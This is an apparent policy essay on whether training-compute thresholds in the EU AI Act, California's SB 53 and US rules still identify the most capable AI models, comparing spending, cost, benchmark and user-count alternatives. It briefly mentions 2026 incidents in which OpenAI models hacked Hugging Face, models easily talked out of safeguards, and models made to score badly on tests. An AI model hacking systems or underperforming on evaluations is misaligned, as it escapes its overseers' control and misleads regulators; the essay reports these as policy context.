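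The projection for 2030 is still quite plausible. Lee expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 15 hours. But the 2030 projection covers models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and if companies keep withholding the details, the public may have no way to check its accuracy. The EU could fix this for its own threshold by publishing the list of systemic-risk models that the Act already requires.

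### Too many models and too few

Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a fixed compute threshold can cover harmless models, whose developers then pay for risk assessments and reports, while missing dangerous models that needed less computation.

Some models below a compute threshold score higher than models above it on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, is over the EU threshold with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scores about 129. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just under that threshold, on Epoch's estimate, and scores about 150. The same pattern appears among OpenAI's models at the American threshold of 10^26, where GPT-4.5 is above the threshold with a score of 138 and GPT-5 is below it with a score of 150.

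These scores measure ability, not danger, and a model can be risky for reasons other than its ability. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's models were below the 10^26 threshold in October 2025, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and to talk out of their safeguards than similar American models.

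California's reports take little work to produce, so missing a capable model matters more there than covering a weak one. The EU can correct both kinds of error case by case, but that takes staff time, and the AI Office's evaluation unit has about one person for each model that Epoch can place above 10^25 FLOP. Changing the threshold would reduce only one kind of error at a time. Raising the EU's threshold would exclude Mistral Large 2 but leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro further below it, while lowering it to include DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also bring in many weaker models.

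## Does training compute still show which models are most capable?

Training compute is still a rough guide to which models are most capable. Among models released at about the same time, the best still tend to come from developers who use a great deal of it. But 10^26 operations now produce a far more capable model than they did in 2023, and the leading models no longer rank in order of the compute used to train them.

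*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of compute from progress that all developers shared and from the advantages of particular companies. Using ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Compute explained 32 per cent of the differences among all the models, but 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best ones.

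Methods matter much more for less capable models than for the most capable ones. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fairly low score fell fiftyfold during the period, and one company's models could differ fortyfold in compute efficiency.

The sample used by Mertens and colleagues ends five months before GPT-5 appeared, and its highest-scoring model is GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which probably leaves out most of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore good evidence about the period when pre-training dominated, but weaker evidence about 2026.

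### Algorithmic efficiency since 2023

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, training methods or data let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b as it had used for GPT-3 roughly five years earlier, yet the newer model does much better on the MMLU benchmark.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives one of the latest published estimates of how quickly models are becoming more efficient to run, at 3.22-fold a year with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This estimate, one of several the paper pools, is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The paper finds that pre-training efficiency improves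 at a similar rate.

Suppose the gain is threefold a year. From 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order, to early December 2026 is 3.1 years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3.1 ≈ 10^26 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^24

A developer could now use about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25, to reach the level of capability that would have taken 10^26 in 2023. Renting the chips would cost about $3 million at Clark's prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chips' performance per dollar has also grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If the compute needed fell at the same threefold annual rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, would now take less than 4 × 10^23. That is not far above the level of compute at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

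The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 7.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 3.1 × 10^20 |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggests sixtyfold. That rate is hard to believe over three years, because it would mean that a single A100 chip, running at its rated speed for eleven days, could train a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^26 operations in 2023.

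Researchers usually estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling by comparing models that reached that level with less and less compute. There are few such models, and companies keep most of the compute figures secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need their own assumptions. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, and Ho concedes that this may have made its estimate as much as nine times too high.

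Efficiency gains may also be larger for developers who use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper concludes that most of the measured progress came from a few changes that help most at large scale. This supports the case for thresholds, because small developers gain less from the same discoveries. But the researchers ran no experiments above 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23.

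Defenders of thresholds can reply that the leading developers are also becoming more efficient while increasing their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can therefore still distinguish the leading developers from the rest, even though the models that can be trained with any fixed amount of compute keep getting more capable.

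Whether this reply works depends on what the threshold is for. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it mainly needs a measure that ranks models. Wiener defended 10^26 as a way to exclude models too weak to cause critical harm. The level of capability needed to cause such harm is fixed, and developers can now reach it with much less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore concludes that a threshold meant to identify dangerous models would have to fall.

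### Reasoning at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more steps. Each step takes inference compute, so the model's capability depends partly on how much compute its user is willing to pay for.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. The American threshold is also ten times the European one. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in how to reason, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of that training and o1's longer answers.

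None of the three rules counts the compute a model uses for inference after release. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the paper gives no measurements to support them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also argues that policymakers may underestimate a model's real-world effect if they ignore inference.

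Counting inference compute would be awkward. A developer cannot know before training how long customers will run the model's reasoning, and the total keeps growing for as long as anyone uses the model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A threshold on total inference compute would pick out the most popular models, which might not be the most capable.

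Cost also limits how much inference can add to a model's capability. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for long reasoning on every hard task, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out. A person who downloads a strong model may be unable to afford to run it at full strength. This protection is temporary because the price of a fixed capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, according to estimates cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

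Developers can also use more training compute to reduce the compute a model needs for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A company with hundreds of millions of users may find that worthwhile, so the most widely used models may continue to get large training runs.

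### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks whose answers software can check. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI found that the methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In its rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what had taken $200 million and $2 million, which cuts the total cost to about a ninth.

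Post-training compute can grow quickly while it is a small share of the total, but not for long. At one estimated rate, tenfold every four months, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, a developer could keep up the pace only by making the whole training run much larger.

It is uncertain how much of a model's training compute should go to post-training. DeepSeek-R1 used about a fifth of its compute this way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated that reinforcement learning should take about 20 per cent of the compute for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. The leading models are far larger, and the trend may not hold at their size.

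Some companies already go well beyond this. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor reports that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot's earlier *Kimi K2* (2025) report gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. If K2.5 took the same amount, Composer 2.5 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in total, including 1.7 × 10^25 by Cursor. Counting only Moonshot's pre-training would put the model well below the EU threshold, although its estimated total is about twice the threshold.

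Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On the same assumptions, that is 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold as well.

The rules handle these operations differently:

| Computation | 2023 order | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by the original developer | Probably counted, but the proposed rule did not settle whether separate runs add up | Counted, apparently including failed attempts | Counted |
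| Reinforcement learning by another company | Unclear | Makes that company a provider if it exceeds a third of the original compute | Seems to make that company a frontier developer only above 10^26 operations of its own |
| Separate models that grade the answers | Not specified | Not counted | Not specified |
| Inference after release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The European and Californian definitions have held up fairly well on reinforcement learning, because lawmakers included later training when it was still a negligible share of training compute.

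### DeepSeek and distillation

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning to a general model, V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations. If post-training accounted for a fifth of that, V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25, yet R1 came close to o1 on some tests within months. R1's training compute was less than half the EU threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American ones.

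Part of the saving came from V3's design. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek's researchers also developed new training methods. It is harder to say how much DeepSeek has gained from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, but the accusation does not establish how much compute they saved.

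R1's own career as a teacher is better documented. Smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trained on R1's outputs, scored as follows on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
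| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but well under half of its score on AIME. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes less than 10^21 operations, which adds very little to the pre-training that Alibaba had already done.

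Ho concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and by much more for a narrow ability. This is a problem for compute thresholds because a model could be dangerous with only a narrow ability, such as attacking computer networks.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that before a student model can be trained on a stronger model's outputs, somebody has to train the stronger model, probably above a threshold, and regulators can examine the capability there before it spreads. Regulators would have little time to do this. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, by several measures, models that run on a single consumer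 graphics card are at most a year behind.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best public American models on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test hacking, however. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot with doing this on far fewer resources and suggests that distillation contributed little.

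Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, on his blog thezvi, he argues that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that its preliminary score on Epoch's index is exactly on the trend for Chinese models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), compared with 1 trillion for K2. Moonshot seems to have caught up partly by building a much bigger model, as defenders of compute thresholds would expect.

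### Hooker's 2024 critique

Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore the ways developers can improve a model's performance while it is answering.

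Hooker recognized early that using more compute during inference can make a model more capable without more training compute. GPT-5 later outperformed OpenAI's previous model with less training compute, and DeepSeek came close to matching a competitor's model with a tenth as much. Training compute of 10^26 operations therefore no longer indicates the same level of capability as it did in 2023.

Later evidence weakens the claim that compute no longer matters much among the most capable models. *Beyond Training* calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is true in the sense that compute does not settle how the leaders rank. But it is misleading if it suggests that a developer can lead without much compute, because the results of Mertens and colleagues indicate otherwise. Hooker's prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce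 risk is still largely untested, since no government has enforced one for long.

### The filter and the incidents of 2026

A threshold used as a first filter needs to catch the few developers whose models are most likely to be dangerous, even if it doesn't rank models correctly. Those developers still spend the most on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Most compute spending goes on experiments, so it indicates who can afford the largest training runs but not how large those runs were. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, accepts thresholds for similar reasons, as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

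The incidents of 2026 are a test of whether training compute still shows which models are most capable. The Hugging Face hack and the attacks that Anthropic disclosed involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's rules already covered both companies because each has models estimated to have used more than 10^25 operations in training. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, and Anthropic appears to expect the law to apply to it.

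The compute thresholds covered the right companies, but this was an easy test. Any threshold near the present ones would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would a list of the best-known AI companies. The evidence is also skewed towards large developers, because they run the most ambitious tests and have staff who notice when something goes wrong. A small developer with no duty to report might have had a similar accident without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

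A company can be a large frontier developer in California even if its leading model is not a frontier model. GPT-5 is probably an example, so SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report an accident involving it. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face hack.

Even where a threshold works, regulators mostly have to trust the developer's compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

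The problems in 2026 came mainly from how the laws define a reportable incident and whether they cover models in testing, so changing either compute threshold would not have helped.

### Missed models and burdened ones

There is more evidence that the EU's 10^25 threshold burdens fairly harmless models than that it misses dangerous ones. Epoch AI lists the Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain model at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If Aramco offered it in the EU, the company would have to notify the Commission, then either contest the presumption or accept the same duties as OpenAI. Mistral Large 2 is also above the threshold. It scores about 37 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which topped Epoch's Capabilities Index with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A low score does not prove that a model is harmless, but a model that far behind adds little to what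 people can already do with better ones.

The 10^25 threshold misses some good models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below it. That model is about 16 points behind GPT-6 Astra, or a little over a year at the recent rate of progress. DeepSeek's earlier R1 was closer to the best models of its day. None of the known serious incidents of 2026 involved a model from a developer below the EU threshold, though the Commission can designate smaller models to deal with such cases.

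The evidence at 10^26 suggests the opposite. The three models with public estimates above that level came from OpenAI and xAI, which can easily meet California's modest requirements. The more serious problem is the capable models that the threshold misses. GPT-5 was among the best models in the world when OpenAI released it, but it and most of its leading rivals were below 10^26. For much of 2025, a threshold at that level would have missed most of the models it was meant to cover. This did no harm at the time, because the federal order was no longer in force and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

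The leading models may since have moved back above 10^26 operations. A speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that figure is roughly right, California's threshold now covers the strongest models but not those that reach the same level some months later with less compute.

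## Can the thresholds be updated, and what could replace them?

Each of the three rules included a way to review or change its threshold. None of the thresholds appears to have changed by early December 2026.

| | Who reviews the number | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, after consulting other departments | Stayed at 10^26 until the order's revocation |
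| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 10^25, under review |
| SB 53 | California Department of Technology, yearly | The legislature, by passing a new law | 10^26, with the first review due on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yearly from 2028 | Congress, and possibly the Commerce Secretary by rule | Never became law |

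The Commerce Secretary had the most discretion and could have raised or lowered the federal threshold without a vote in Congress, but the department's proposed rule kept it at 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would restore the Secretary's power to raise the threshold, but not to lower it.

In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, according to the European Commission's copy of the text. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leaders. The second reason probably matters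 more, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones.

California's Department of Technology can only advise on changes to the thresholds. Each year it must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient and gives no end date for the reports. If legislators acted on the first report in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

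The department must assess whether the definition still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Wiener had defended 10^26 for a different reason, which was to exclude models too weak to cause critical harm. If the leading models keep growing, the department's test would favour a higher threshold, even if models trained with much less compute can by then cause the harm Wiener had in mind. The department must also consider whether "frontier developer" covers only companies that are themselves at the frontier, so it could recommend exempting a company that passes 10^26 several years after the leaders did.

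The draft Great American AI Act would similarly have required the director of the federal AI standards center to recommend changes to key definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commerce Secretary could have written rules to implement the act, for example on which changes to a model are substantial, but it is unclear whether those rules could have changed the threshold.

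### The Commission's review

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. The change would especially matter to Mistral because a threshold of 10^26 would exclude Mistral Large 2. Yoshua Bengio, who has no obvious interest in lighter rules for Mistral, also supported a revision.

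The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which is consistent with the Digital Omnibus not changing the threshold.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note put the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first and "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt anything on the criteria that year.

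Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though experts and governments were urging one. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's overview of the duties describes the threshold as "currently under review", but the Commission does not seem to have published a new number or a date for one.

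A developer planning to use 3 × 10^25 operations next year has to prepare for the systemic-risk duties without knowing whether they will still apply. But the summer of 2026 would have been a bad time to raise the threshold. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a tenfold increase would have removed the presumption from one of OpenAI's main models just after other OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face.

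### Expert advice to raise the threshold

The Commission had already received outside advice to choose 10^26. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre (2025) announced six studies by external experts on how to classify general-purpose models. They cover training compute, generality, capabilities, modified models, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. The studies give the experts' views, not the Commission's.

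Erben and colleagues, who wrote the study on compute, recommend 10^26 because the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than mark a fixed level of capability. Two of the four authors have a stake in the idea. Lennart Heim co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute thresholds, and Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, whose estimates such a threshold would rely on.

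Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, but there are also two arguments for raising it. A capability that was dangerous at first may become less so once people have defences against it. The EU's AI Office also has limited staff. If a higher threshold covered only 10 to 20 models, the office's evaluation unit would have two to four people per model, compared with about one now.

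Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. If a dangerous capability became available with less compute, they would rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models.

The argument for a top tier is sound, but 10^26 may be the wrong threshold. Epoch can place only three models above 10^26, well short of 10. The undisclosed models of 2026 may fill the gap, but the Commission would need to know their compute to tell. The predicted surge in models above 10^25 has not appeared in public data either. The study's projections for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, and Epoch's count of at least 36 is near the bottom of that range.

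The study also considers how to keep the threshold current. One option is a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The largest in Epoch's data is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 would be above it, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, while Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 would be below. This would be a good result, but it would change if the forum post's speculative estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos 5 is right. The threshold would then be 1.3 × 10^26, and GPT-5 would be below it.

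Erben and colleagues also object that companies could not plan around a threshold set by a formula, because it would move whenever a competitor announced a bigger model. They add that a leading developer could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and that the formula would ignore gains in algorithmic efficiency.

Another option is to review the threshold at fixed intervals. The study's summary suggests doing so twice a year, considering how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how quickly efficiency is rising. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for compute doubling in that time. But companies could time their training runs around the reviews.

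The study's main text leans towards a third option, a permanent expert body that continuously assesses the threshold. This body could publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a company starting a six-month training run would have some warning. This is probably the best of the three options, though it needs experienced staff, and the AI Office is short of them.

All this assumes that the most advanced models will continue to take the most compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds would stop working if developers improved their existing base models with post-training that takes little compute, instead of training new ones. They saw no sign of this, but GPT-5, released two months before the studies came out, was at least a partial example.

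### A cheap model that every compute threshold misses

The alternatives are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical model. Suppose a company with 40 employees and $20 million in annual revenue trains a model using 6 × 10^24 operations, which costs about $6 million at Clark's prices. The company spends a total of $30 million a year on AI development. Its model performs nearly as well as the best public models on most tests, and it offers the model in California and the EU.

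The model is below every compute threshold discussed so far except the Commission's indicative line for general-purpose models. Lowering the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 would cover it, along with many old and weak models. California has no power to designate it individually. The Commission could, but would first have to find out how capable it was.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

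*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount per year on AI research and development, or on compute. Dean Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

They think training compute is a bad proxy, though they accept that the law often has to use proxies. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company could cover o1-mini and whatever OpenAI built next, without anyone counting operations.

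Counting compute is also likely to get harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then training a successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor inherits its predecessor's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Models that keep learning after release would also erase the line between training and use. If each state answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in the next, even if both states set their threshold at 10^26.

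Some risks also relate to a company as a whole more than to any one of its models. For example, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a spy might steal a new training method. Dangerous properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A company-wide rule could apply during training even if nobody had yet established that the unfinished model qualified. This would have helped with the incidents of July 2026, when nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute its internal research model had used.

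A spending threshold would have its own problems. Legislators would have to decide which salaries count as AI research spending, and whether to include a carmaker's work on self-driving. Companies could move spending to affiliates unless the law counted their spending together. The threshold would also need regular updates as wages and chip prices changed.

Any spending threshold designed for the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to cover would exempt the small company by a wide margin. Those firms spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their most advanced systems, while the small company spends $30 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept this exemption, since their main aim is for the public and the government to learn about new risks where those risks first appear. That aim is reasonable as long as the first dangerous model comes from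 a big developer, but it does less to address a cheap copy released a year later.

The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. Its upper tiers start at $1 billion of AI spending, but a company that spent that much would have no obligations under the act if all its models stayed below 10^26 operations.

### Revenue and training cost

Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's sales, not its models. The small company, with $20 million in revenue, would be far below California's $500 million threshold for heavier duties and below the $50 million floor in the Great American AI Act draft.

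Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, bases its thresholds on the cost of computing instead of the amount used. A "large developer" must have built a foundation model using at least $5 million of computing at market prices, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). It must also have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models in the past 12 months, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

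Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* would require large developers to write and follow safety protocols for "critical risks", which it defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. LegiList's *HB 4668* page listed the bill as in committee in March 2026.

The small company meets the first test, since its model cost $6 million, but not the second. The first test would also soon stop covering such a model. At Clark's 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 5 × 10^24 operations. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, as Epoch estimates, $5 million would buy about 10^25 operations two years later. A developer could then use twice as much compute, and better algorithms, before the test applied.

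Erben and colleagues see "little upside" in cost thresholds because it is unclear whether staff and failed experiments count, cost estimates are very uncertain, and regulators would have to adjust for falling prices as well as for algorithmic efficiency. The uncertainty of estimates is less of a problem for Michigan's bill, which values computing at market prices, but an outsider would still face the difficulty of counting how much computing was used.

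The effect of a cost test depends on whether a model must meet both it and the compute threshold, or only one of them. An early version of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. SB 3444, a bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they met certain conditions, requires only one of the two. As computing gets cheaper, almost any model that costs more than $100 million will have passed 10^26 operations already, so the Illinois cost test adds very little. New York's cost test, like the one in SB 1047, would have exempted more models each year.

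### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would assess the small company's model by its performance, regardless of what it cost. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, works out a way to do this for the AI Act.

Regulators would first choose a varied set of benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They would then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier research that the study cites, three such combinations explained 97 per cent of the variation. Regulators would use the weights to combine a model's results into one overall score, and would classify the model as having high-impact capabilities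 if it scored at least as well as a chosen reference model.

The study's worked example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models, with GPT-4o as the reference model. A model that did badly on one benchmark would not need to be tested on the others, which would save effort. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, with help from an expert group.

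Like a compute threshold, a reference model can stay fixed or be updated as models improve. If regulators kept GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the test would measure a fixed level of capability and cover more models every year. If they replaced it each time a better model came out, the test would track the most capable models, and a model could drop out of the rules without becoming any less dangerous. A six-monthly update makes the second option easier, but legislators would still have to choose between the two.

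The method measures general ability, as the AI Act's definition requires, but it would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that programming benchmarks, for instance, cannot be used to assess biological capabilities. They also warn that the patterns behind the overall score may shift as models and benchmarks change.

A company could still deliberately make its model score badly. The study proposes countermeasures and suggests keeping some benchmarks private so that developers cannot train on the questions. Erben and colleagues note that even without manipulation, scores depend on how testers word their prompts. A capability threshold also cannot give the advance notice that a compute threshold does.

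The small company's model would very likely qualify if somebody tested it. For that to happen, the law would have to require small developers to run the benchmarks and report the scores, or a regulator would have to test new models itself.

*A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* proposes deciding whether a model is general-purpose by measuring its ability in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. This could replace the Commission's rough threshold of 10^23 operations, but testing thousands of small models would take far more work than estimating their compute.

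### Combining criteria

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended in June 2025 that policymakers combine compute with other criteria for most purposes. It distinguished between measures of the developer, the cost of making a model, what the model can do, and its effects once people use it, and considered compute the most attractive measure of cost. It also advised lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the threshold value.

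The report expressed scepticism about generic measures of a company, such as its number of employees. That scepticism applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, spending on AI, which is much more specific than headcount.

The number of users is one possible addition. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model and requiring companies to report the figure once it passes a certain level. Some harms grow with use even if the model is mediocre. For example, a biased model does more damage with 100 million users than with 1,000. However, a small company's model would not qualify until it became popular, and a model that could help with a cyberattack needs only one malicious user to cause harm.

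Combining criteria narrows a law if a model must meet all of them, as in SB 53's upper tier and Michigan's bill, and widens it if meeting any one is enough.

| Test | Would it cover the small company's model? | When could the company know? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 or 10^26 operations | No | Before training |
| A tenth of the largest known training run | No | Before training, unless the threshold moves |
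| $1 billion a year in AI spending | No | Before training |
| Michigan's two cost tests | No, it passes only the first | Before training |
| $500 million in revenue | No | Before training |
| Benchmark scores close to the leaders' | Yes | After training |
| Number of users | Only if it becomes popular | After release |
| Compute *and* revenue | No | Before training |
| Compute *or* benchmark scores | Yes | After training |

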